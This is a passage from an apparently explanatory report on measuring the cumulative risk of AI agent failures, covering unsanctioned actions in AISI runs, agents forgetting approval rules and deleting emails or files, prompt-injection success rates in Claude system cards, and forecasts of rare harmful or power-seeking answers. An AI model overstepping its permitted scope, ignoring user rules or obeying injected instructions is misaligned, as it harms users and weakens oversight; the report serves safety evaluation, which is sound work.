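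AISI also reports that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The count of 19 depends on how AISI divided that activity into separate actions, much more so than the number of affected runs does.

A rate per message would look far more reassuring than a rate per run. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by a security company, reports more than 212,000 messages across the 122 runs. That is roughly one unsanctioned action per 11,000 messages, but one in 12 runs had at least one such action.

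The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and reused what agents in earlier runs had left behind. One run could therefore raise the risk in another, and compounding 8.2% over more runs would ignore this. The rate also comes from an unusual setting. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve without going beyond the intended scope, and AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

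### A bound that counts opportunities

Most actions in a run offer no chance to break a given safety rule. An agent that must ask before deleting an email can break that rule only when it is about to delete one. Shen and colleagues call such a moment a safety-critical opportunity and use it as their unit of exposure.

In a failure called GHOST, an agent overlooks a safety rule from much earlier in a conversation. For example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. The agent follows both instructions at first. After a long unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume the cleaning, and it deletes emails without asking. Nobody has attacked the agent or withdrawn the rule.

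Shen and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form as the one that Li and colleagues give in *TRACE*, but n counts opportunities instead of turns of a conversation. If the hazard is at least ε at every opportunity, whatever has happened before, then

cumulative risk over n opportunities ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

This holds because at each opportunity, at least a fraction ε of the runs that are still safe become unsafe. The probability that a run is still safe therefore shrinks to at most 1 − ε times its previous value each time, and after n opportunities it is at most (1 − ε)^n.

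The choice of unit matters when an analyst applies a rate from one kind of work to another. If only ten of the 200 actions in the earlier example are opportunities, the rate of 0.1% per action corresponds to a hazard of 2% per opportunity. If that hazard is constant, the risk per run is still 18%. In a job where 50 of the 200 actions are opportunities, the same hazard gives a risk of 64% per run, while the rate per action would still give 18%.

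Shen and colleagues also prove a result for runs that never end. If the lower bounds on the hazard at successive opportunities add up to infinity, a violation is certain to happen eventually. But if an agent's hazard falls quickly enough, a violation isn't inevitable, even if the hazard always stays above zero. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of remaining safe after n opportunities is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero. With hazards of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that chance never falls below one half.

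The lower bound can show that an agent is too dangerous but not that it is safe, because the actual risk may be much higher. Showing that an agent is safe requires a ceiling on the hazard, which gives Li's upper limit on the risk.

### How a long history changes the hazard

Shen and colleagues built 103 scenarios to measure how often agents overlook old rules when using tools such as email, files and payments. Each scenario had four versions. The conversation before the agent resumed its task was either short or long, and the user either repeated the safety rule when the agent resumed or left it in the earlier conversation. The long conversations had 56 to 160 turns and about 6,000 tokens. Seven models attempted every version five times.

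GPT-5.5 completed the task but broke the rule in 1.0% of attempts in three of the four versions. In the fourth, where the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the rule, it did so in 12.4%. The task and the rule were the same in all four versions, so the increase came from the conversation history and the rule's position in it.

The researchers count a GHOST event when a model completes a long-conversation case safely if the rule is repeated but unsafely if it isn't. The rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% for Kimi-K2.6 to 27.8% for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model. These figures exclude attempts in which the agent broke the rule and then didn't finish the task, so they may understate how often agents broke it.

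The experiment does not test the bound directly, because the agent resumes only one task in each case. The 11.5% figure also cannot be used as ε, the minimum hazard at each opportunity, because it is an average over scenarios, some of which may be nearly harmless. If it were a minimum, ten opportunities would bring the risk to at least 70%. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5, from 6.4% to 17.1%, is based on 515 pairs of attempts but is about as wide as 140 independent tests would give, which suggests that the same scenarios tended to fail repeatedly.

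Shen and colleagues also tried a defence that puts the relevant old rule back into the current conversation and checks each action against it before the action takes effect. With this defence, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in the tests, and Qwen3.5-4B's rate of unsafe completions fell from 31.1% to 1.9%. The drop is further evidence that these agents broke the rules because they had lost track of them.

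### Earlier actions that raise later hazards

An agent's own actions can also increase the danger of what it does next. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, proposes that this happens in two stages. Over a long interaction, the agent's actions move the system into a risky state, which then makes further risky actions more likely. The paper models both stages with a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends on the current state and the chosen action. The effect occurred in an experiment based on a traffic-monitoring task, which supports the mechanism but gives no general estimate of its size.

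Tests on short runs can understate the risk of long runs if a run can move into a riskier state. Suppose, for illustration, that an action has a 0.01% chance of causing a violation in a normal state and a 1% chance in a risky one. Each action also has a 0.5% chance of moving the run from the normal state to the risky one, where it stays. In a test with 20-action runs, about 1.1% of runs would contain a violation. An analyst who assumed a constant rate per action would then predict violations in 10% of 200-action runs, but the actual figure would be 41%. Few of the short runs spend long in the risky state, so the test hardly measures the violation rate there.

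In METR's data, the hazard of failing a task appears to decline as the task goes on. Violations may not follow this pattern, because they can become more likely as an agent gains access to more data or runs short of space. Rahman and colleagues report that many of the unsafe actions they observed came late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed other resources to keep going.

As with task errors, a higher hazard adds to cumulative risk only if it comes before the first violation. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, tested how models act when the record of earlier steps already contains harmful actions. Each of 100 short scenarios forced three harmful actions into the record and then let the model choose among four options, two safe and two unsafe. One harmful action was enough to shift Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview towards unsafe choices, while GPT-5.5 shifted only after three.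 Within each family of safety-trained models, the most capable model was the most affected.

If the agent itself took the harmful actions in its history, its run was already unsafe. But agents sometimes continue from a history that another model produced or an attacker forged. A harmful history of this kind makes the agent's own first violation more likely at each step, which raises the share of unsafe runs.

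Some researchers replace the single rate with a model of the run's current state. *SafetyDrift* tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can still be undone. It sorts the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels, from safe to violated. An analyst can then estimate the chance of moving from each level to the others and calculate how likely a run is to reach a violation within a given number of steps. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a broader state that includes the user's request, everything the agent has observed and the safety cost accumulated so far. In its model, the next state also depends on the action the agent chooses.

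Both approaches need much more data than a single average does. They also depend on the state including whatever makes the next action dangerous. For instance, a model whose state includes only data access and tool use could not represent the forgotten rule in the GHOST experiment.

### Permitted steps that form a forbidden sequence

Sometimes no single action breaks a rule, but the actions together do harm. Suppose an agent may read confidential customer records, write summaries and send summaries to an outside supplier. Each step passes a check when judged alone, but together they can deliver confidential information to the supplier. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that acceptable actions can gradually bring about an unsafe state in which normally safe actions no longer are. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon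 models* (2026) reports from the company's internal use of a long-running model that steps which look acceptable one at a time can add up to an outcome nobody would have approved.

A run can do harm without any step failing its check, so the measured failure rate per action can be zero while the share of harmful runs is not. Adding or compounding the per-action rates then also gives zero, so even the union bound does not limit the share of harmful runs.

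The formulas work again if the check at each step includes the history. The email to the supplier then counts as a violation because of what the agent read earlier, and the hazard at that step includes the chance of completing a forbidden sequence. Shen and colleagues define violations this way. Their forbidden region contains unacceptable results as well as prohibited actions, and their test software checks the sequence of tool calls and the final state.

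Automated judges often make mistakes in this kind of step-by-step assessment. On *HINTBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 out of 100 at deciding whether a whole run was unsafe, but only 46 at finding the risky steps and naming their general type, even though a guess within three steps counted as correct. The two scores use somewhat different measures, and researchers had inserted most of the risky steps. In a study of naturally occurring task errors by Rahman and colleagues, the best of six leading models located the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A violation rate per action based on such judges may therefore be less accurate than a rate per run from the same judges.

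## When does an average failure rate misstate cumulative risk?

Compounding an average failure rate gives the right cumulative risk if every trial is an independent draw from the mix of situations behind the average. The result is too high if the same situation keeps coming up, and too low if the trials are a fixed sequence of independent steps, some riskier than others. In Anthropic's published tests of repeated attacks on AI agents, compounding the average overstates the cumulative risk, in one case by a factor of nine.

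### One average and three totals

Suppose a tester tries an agent in many scenarios, such as summarising an email or filling in a web form, and the agent fails in 5% of trials. Over ten trials, the expected number of failures is 0.5. The chance of at least one failure could be 10%, 40% or 50%, depending on how the failures are distributed.

Suppose one in ten scenarios is vulnerable, meaning the agent fails in it half the time, and the agent never fails in the others. A user who encounters ten scenarios drawn independently at random has a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of a failure in each, so the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

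Another user of the same agent repeats a single scenario ten times. There is a 90% chance that the scenario is safe and never fails, and a 10% chance that it is vulnerable, in which case ten tries include at least one failure 99.9% of the time. The cumulative risk is therefore about 10%.

Suppose an agent does a job with ten fixed steps. Nine never fail and one fails half the time. The average failure rate per step is 5%, but every run includes the step that can fail, so the cumulative risk is 50%.

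Measuring the 5% more precisely would not help anyone choose between these totals. The user who repeats one scenario has the lowest risk because their failures are bunched, with an average of five if any occur. Violations can be bunched within a few runs in much the same way.

### When the same unknown rate applies to every trial

The user who repeats one scenario faces a failure rate p that is unknown but the same on every try. Write p̄ for the average of p over all scenarios. For a given p, the chance of getting through n tries without a failure is (1 − p)^n. As a function of p, this is a convex curve, which means that it never dips below any of its tangent lines. The tangent at p̄ gives

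(1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − p̄)^n − n(1 − p̄)^(n − 1) × (p − p̄).

Averaging both sides over the scenarios removes the last term, because p − p̄ averages zero. What remains is

average of (1 − p)^n ≥ (1 − p̄)^n.

The cumulative risk is therefore no higher than the risk found by compounding the average failure rate. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any convex function. For two tries, the gap between the two risks equals the variance of p. In the example the variance is 0.0225, so the cumulative risk is 7.5%, while compounding the average gives 9.75%.

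The gap arises because the hazard falls with each success. A success is evidence that the scenario is safe, though the scenario's own failure rate never changes. After one success, the probability that the scenario is vulnerable drops from 10% to 5.3%, so the hazard on the second try is 2.6% instead of 5%. After five successes, the hazard is about 0.2%. The mixture of easy and hard tasks that Ord suspected in METR's data would lower the hazard in the same way.

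### When the steps have different known rates

In the ten-step job, each step has its own rate and the steps are independent. Take two steps with rates p̄ + d and p̄ − d. The chance that both go right is

(1 − p̄ − d) × (1 − p̄ + d) = (1 − p̄)² − d²,

which is less than (1 − p̄)² unless the rates are equal.

The same argument works for a longer sequence. If the rates differ, at least one is above the average and at least one is below it. Moving two such rates towards each other by equal amounts, until one of them reaches the average, keeps the average of all the rates the same and does not lower survival. At most n − 1 such moves make every rate equal to p̄, so survival in the original sequence was no higher than (1 − p̄)^n. This is the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, and it implies that compounding the average understates the risk whenever the rates differ.

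Compounding an average failure rate can overstate cumulative risk by much more than it can understate it. If one hidden cause makes all n trials fail or succeed together, compounding a small average overstates the risk by a factor of nearly n. When compounding understates the risk, the union bound still caps the true total at n × p̄, so the true total is never more than 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58, times the compounded one. In the ten-step job, the true total is 1.25 times as large.

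This limit holds no matter how the trials depend on one another, as long as p̄ is the average over those trials. If an analyst compounds a rate and gets a total ten times too low, the rate was averaged over a different set of trials.

### Repeated attacks on Claude models

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey it. Anthropic reports the success rates of these attacks for single and repeated attempts in its system cards, which describe its tests of each Claude model. Analysts can compare the repeated-attempt rates with those they calculate by compounding the single-attempt rates.

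Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Expert attackers had competed to break various models, and Gray Swan kept the attacks that worked on several of them. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% after one attempt with an attack from this pool, 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Compounding the 4.7% rate would give 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

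The prediction is fairly good at ten attempts but far off at a hundred, because the average hazard per attempt falls from about 4% over the first ten attempts to 0.65% over the next ninety. A simple mixture reproduces this well. If each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, the success rates are 4.7% after one attempt, 34.0% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred.

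That fit doesn't prove that the other 37% of scenarios are safe. If attacks succeeded there once in 10,000 attempts, the cumulative success rate would be less than half a percentage point higher after 100 attempts, but after 10,000 attempts it would be 86% instead of 63%.

These rates also cover more than hidden instructions. The Opus 4.5 card has one chart for indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside data, and another that also includes direct attacks by a malicious user and attempts to bypass the model's safety rules. The card for Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.6, lists Opus 4.5 at 16.5% after a hundred indirect attempts, with corrected grading. The 63% therefore almost certainly comes from the combined chart.

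Other developers' models also have lower cumulative failure rates than compounding predicts. In an Anthropic chart that the programmer Simon Willison describes on his blog, the rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts are 12.6%, 58.2% and 87.8% for GPT-5.1, and 12.5%, 60.7% and 92.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. For both models, compounding predicts 74% after ten attempts and almost 100% after a hundred.

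### Agents that use a screen

The gap is much clearer in Anthropic's tests of computer use, where the agent operates a graphical interface. The attacker is Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that refines its attacks over 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (a mode in which the model reasons at length first) and no added safeguards.

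If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, a scenario would have about a one in 10^17 chance of withstanding 200 attempts. In the test, 21.4% of the scenarios withstood all 200. The other 78.6% matches 11 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic gives for the same kind of test in a later card.

The "one attempt" figure of 17.8% must be an average over many attempts, because a single try at each of 14 scenarios could only give a multiple of 7.1%. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic labels the column more clearly, as the fraction of all attempts that succeeded, and lists beside it the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

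For Opus 5 in computer use, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. Compounding 0.54% over the 200 attempts per scenario predicts at least one success in 66% of scenarios, or about nine of the 14. The observed share, one in 14, is a rough estimate because there are so few scenarios, but even the top of its 95% interval is 34%, well below the predicted 66%.

Opus 5 had almost the same rate per attempt in a coding test, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the successes were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%). That is more than four times the share of scenarios broken in the other test, although chance could account for some of the difference.

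The table compares compounding with the published results. The Claude figures are for models without added safeguards, except those for Opus 4.5. The Opus 5 results for coding, computer use and the browser are with extended thinking.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success per attempt | Compounding predicts | Measured total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attack pool | 10 | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
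| Opus 4.5, same pool | 100 | 4.7% | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 200 | 17.8% | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 0.56% | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, newer attack pool | 15 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer attack pool | 15 | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

The newer pool contains 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios, with the attacks chosen because they worked on many models. An attempt is again one try with an attack from the pool. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is presumably the average chance of success over the different sets of 15 attempts an attacker might make. It can't be the share of scenarios broken, because one scenario in 28 would be 3.6%.

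### How far these results can be trusted

Rounding matters for the smallest rates. Opus 5's reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, which compounds to between 2.2% and 3.7% over 15 attempts. The measured 2.0% is just below that range, but sampling error adds further uncertainty, so this is only weak evidence against independence. GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test because rounding changes its compounded prediction by less than one percentage point, and the measured 20.0% is only about half that prediction. Anthropic tested Sol through its public service, possibly with safeguards switched on, but this doesn't affect a comparison between Sol's own rates.

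Compounding can also misstate cumulative risk when an attacker adapts. If the attacker learns from its failures, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so compounding the true first-attempt rate gives too low a total. But an attacker may also keep using an attack that worked, which concentrates successes in one scenario and makes the compounded average too high. The averages in the Shade tests cover all 200 attempts, so they include both effects. The results show that successes cluster by scenario, but not how much of the clustering comes from differences between scenarios and how much from an attacker repeating what worked. In the coding test, Shade had also trained against earlier models, so the test only partly measures how an attacker would adapt to Opus 5.

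The totals also don't transfer directly to real attacks. Anthropic reasonably points out that its test attackers optimise directly against the test scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. In its earlier card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic also reasonably warned about a different group, determined attackers with enough time, who would probably do better than the benchmark showed.

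### Progress on one measure and not the other

A lower success rate per attempt does not necessarily mean that a persistent attacker will succeed in fewer scenarios. In the stronger computer-use test, the rate per attempt fell from 28.0% for Opus 4.5 to 17.8% for Opus 4.6, but the rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% for both. Making attacks harder lowers the rate per attempt, but it lowers the rate after 200 attempts only if some scenarios become so hard that nearly every attempt fails.

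Added safeguards can have the same mixed effect. For coding agents, Anthropic added probes that check what an agent reads for signs of an injected instruction. The attack success rate per attempt against Claude Mythos 5 fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes are small enough to be noise, but a buyer who saw only the rate per attempt would think the probes had helped a little.

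Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection evaluation in the card. To estimate cumulative risk from this comparison, a user needs the attack success rate for the number of attempts an attacker is likely to make. The ratio between models' success rates can also change with the number of attempts. In the newer attack pool, attacks succeeded about 15 times as often against Sol as against Opus 5 on a single attempt, but ten times as often within 15 attempts.

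### One weak product among strong ones

The compounded average was too high in all these tests, but it is not always a safe upper limit. It comes close when the average describes the user's own exposure, because the true total can then be at most 1.58 times the compounded total. Published averages often describe a different exposure, and then the compounded total can be far too low.

An average over several products can misstate cumulative risk. Without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in coding, 0.82% in computer use and 29.7% in a web browser. Anthropic doesn't pool these rates, but pooling them would give about 3.7%, mostly because the coding test had 8,000 attempts and the browser test only 1,290. The pooled rate depends on how the testers divided their attempts among the products, not on how customers use the model.

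An attacker can choose the weakest product. Compounding an average failure rate of 3.7% over ten attempts gives 31%, but ten attempts at each browser environment broke 71 of the 129, or 55%, so the formula alone can't explain the error. The browser figures are for the model without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

The technology news site VentureBeat argues for separate rates by citing the results for Opus 4.6, which resisted every attack in coding, while attackers broke most computer-use scenarios within 200 attempts. In a later article on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat cites rates of 2.09% in coding and 0.5% in the browser, both with safeguards, and remarks that "A blended number covers neither." VentureBeat also warns that the browser rate depends on safeguards built into Anthropic's own products. A company that connects to the model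 directly doesn't get those safeguards and can't rely on that rate.

### Users who keep meeting the same scenario

A correct average over users can differ from the risk that almost every user faces. In the example of an agent with one vulnerable scenario in ten, users who each repeat one scenario ten times face an average cumulative risk of 10%, but the risk is zero for nine in ten of them and 99.9% for the rest.

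The computer-use results for Opus 5 show a similar pattern. Attackers broke only one of the 14 scenarios, where 15 of 200 attempts (7.5%) succeeded. If that rate were constant, a user whose daily work matched this scenario would have a 54% chance of at least one successful attack in ten attempts. The average chance across all 14 scenarios would be 3.9%. Compounding the overall rate of 0.54% gives 5%, which overstates the average user's risk and understates the affected user's by a factor of ten.

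A company that serves many such users needs to calculate the risk for each user first, then compound it across users. Suppose ten users each repeat their own scenario ten times, with one scenario in ten vulnerable as before. Each user has a 10% chance of at least one failure. If the users are independent, the chance that at least one of them has a failure is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Compounding the 5% rate over all 100 tries would give 99.4%.

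The general method is to calculate the risk within each scenario, over the number of times one user repeats it, before averaging or compounding. This requires a separate success rate for each scenario. The number of broken scenarios, which Anthropic publishes beside the rate per attempt, is a useful substitute for these rates if the user expects about as many attempts as the test allowed.

### Tests that differ from real use

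The average failure rate also changes if real use contains a different mix of scenarios from the test, even if the agent behaves the same way in each scenario. Suppose the agent fails in 50% of trials in vulnerable scenarios and never fails in others. If vulnerable scenarios make up 10% of the test but 40% of a customer's work, the failure rate per trial rises from 5% in the test to 40% × 50% = 20% for the customer. Over ten fresh scenarios, the cumulative risk is 89% instead of 40%.

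An analyst who has a separate rate for each kind of scenario can correct for this by weighting the rates by real use:

real average = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ,

where each w is the share of real trials that are of one kind, and each p is the failure rate for that kind. The total for fresh, independent draws then follows from compounding the corrected average.

The share of trials that contain an attack is often the hardest weight to estimate. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic found that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. That rate is per attack encountered, not per page visited. Suppose an agent visits 10,000 pages and attacks succeed independently. If one page in 1,000 carries an attack, the agent encounters ten attacks and the cumulative risk is about 13%. If one page in 100 does, it encounters a hundred and the risk is about 76%.

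The choice of attacks can also distort the average. Both Gray Swan pools favour attacks that work on many models, so their attacks are stronger than a random sample would be, but they may miss an attack that works on only one model. Anthropic cautions that its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the newer pool are not directly comparable with the others, because people developed the attacks partly against that model. It also warns that a fixed set of known attacks can make a model look safer than it is against new ones. Reweighting can't correct for this, because untried kinds of attack have no measured failure rate.

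## What can a limited test say about millions of uses?

A test with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but that bound is far too high for a product with millions of uses unless the test has tens of millions of runs. Researchers can learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query (a message to the model) came to producing a failure, and extrapolating from the closest ones. These forecasts are often accurate to within a factor of ten if future queries resemble the tested ones.

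### The rule of three

Suppose a tester draws n tasks independently from real use, runs an agent once on each and sees no failures. If the failure rate per run is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

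p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, 1,000 clean runs give a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be much lower. The limit means only that a rate above 0.3% would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic in reverse to calculate that a behaviour with a rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000 conversations.

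To keep the cumulative risk over a million runs at or below 5%, the failure rate per run, p, must satisfy 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000 ≤ 0.05, so it can be at most one in 19.5 million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 58 million test runs without a failure. For any number of planned runs, the test must be ln 0.05 / ln 0.95, or 58.4, times as large. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement from 58 million runs to about 92 million. If the test is only as large as the planned use and has no failures, the upper limit on the cumulative risk, at the same confidence level, is 95%.

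A tester who assumes beforehand that all failure rates from 0 to 100% are equally likely needs fewer runs. After n clean runs, the chance that the next N are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + N + 1). For a million runs, reaching a 95% chance still takes about 19 million clean tests, and that number depends on the starting assumption.

The rule of three still holds when some tasks are riskier than others, as long as each test is drawn independently from the same mix of tasks as real use. A thousand runs spread over ten scenarios provide much less evidence than one run on each of a thousand scenarios, because when risks are unequal, failures cluster in the riskier scenarios.

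Testers also have to notice a failure when it occurs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an automated OpenAI audit that searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit would catch any that appeared at least ten times. To keep the chance of missing any of them to 5%, they used the union bound and allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each one. The lowest rate that satisfies this is 0.00286%, or 20 expected appearances in the sample, compared with three under the rule of three. The audit found nothing new, but a kind of misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur about 28 times in a million replies.

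### Extrapolating from near misses

A simple count of failures treats all harmless replies alike. But a language model normally chooses its replies partly at random, so a query that produced a refusal might produce a harmful answer one time in a hundred or one time in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the query's elicitation probability. With one reply to each query, compounding these probabilities gives the cumulative risk. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test probably contains none of them. The researchers therefore estimate how high the probabilities would go in a larger set:

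1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score estimates the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest estimates the level that one in 100 reaches.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points: ln(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b, where a is negative.
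5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The forecast score for the worst of n queries is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel distribution, which makes the line in step 4 nearly straight at high scores. They give an informal reason to expect this pattern but do not prove it, and they rely on tests of the forecasts.

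The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100 and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it is two-thirds of what it was, and each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again.

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Basis |
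|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

If all the probabilities follow this line, a million queries produce about 1.3 failures on average, and the chance of at least one is above 70%. Sampling one reply to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly have shown no failures, and the rule of three would then have given an upper bound of 3,000 failures per million queries. The forecast is much more precise only because it assumes that the probabilities follow the line.

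### How accurate were these forecasts?

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, first tested the method on requests for dangerous information. They chose 10 chemical and 9 biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of the probability of any harmful reply.

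The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by an average factor of more than 2,000. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, though, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

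Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. Forecasts made by fitting a line to the top ten scores were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts made by fitting a bell curve to all the scores. For cumulative risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20. If the forecast risk is 1%, the actual risk could easily be 0.05% or 20%.

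The results were better in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which measured how often the model's sampled replies contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of 1.5, while an estimate based on the worst query in the test set was off by a factor of 3. When no test query succeeded more than half the time but a later query did, the method predicted that later success three times out of four.

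Jones and colleagues also forecast choices that nobody was trying to provoke. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate about 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They gave the same model these prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice the more likely one, the error rose to 14 points. The researchers acknowledge that answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does in real work.

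None of these experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they lacked the resources to test this. They also warn that a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries are in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear.

### Measuring very small probabilities

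The method needs each query's elicitation probability, which takes a lot of computation to measure when harmful replies are rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it checks only one reply per request. The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it replied 10,000 times to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

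Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events. They adjust the model's internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse, which produces an unsafe version that gives harmful replies much more often. They draw k replies from the unsafe version, have another language model judge which are harmful, and correct for the change of model:

estimated p = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of (original model's probability of the reply) / (unsafe version's probability of the reply).

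For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply to a query once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version does so half the time. A sample of 500 replies from the unsafe version contains about 250 harmful ones, with an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is then (250 × 1/5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing a harmful one.

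The correction works well only if the unsafe version readily produces the same harmful replies as the original. A strongly altered model may produce different ones, and the estimate then varies a lot from sample to sample. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original, or switch back to the original partway through a reply, and pick the settings that work best on a tenth of the queries.

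Angell and colleagues' method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In a plot of its estimates from 1,000 samples against ordinary estimates from 10,000, most queries lay near the line of exact agreement. The ordinary estimates are a rough standard for rare replies, since ten harmful replies in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. The comparison also leaves out queries for which ordinary sampling found no harm, so estimates such as five in a trillion, for one query to the model Phi-4, are unchecked.

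A footnote in the paper adds the per-query chances of harm when it should compound them. For a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, it gives the daily probability of at least one harmful reply as about 1 instead of 0.63.

The team then tested whether estimates for some queries could predict the risk from others. They had the model Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, which made 7,725 queries, and split these at random into 30% for evaluation and 70% for a simulated deployment. If F is the share of evaluation queries with an elicitation probability no higher than some threshold, then the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is

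1 − F^n.

This is the same compounding formula, with the arrival of a dangerous query as the "failure." Angell and colleagues report that the predictions were reliable at several thresholds, but they show the agreement only in a chart and give no average error.

The test was also easy. The deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and almost every query in it had a reworded twin among the evaluation queries. The result shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of known requests, but it doesn't show that they carry over to new requests. Unlike Jones and colleagues' line, the formula can't extrapolate beyond the worst query in the test. If none of the roughly 2,300 evaluation queries exceeds a threshold, the predicted risk is zero, although by the rule of three up to 0.13% of new queries might exceed it.

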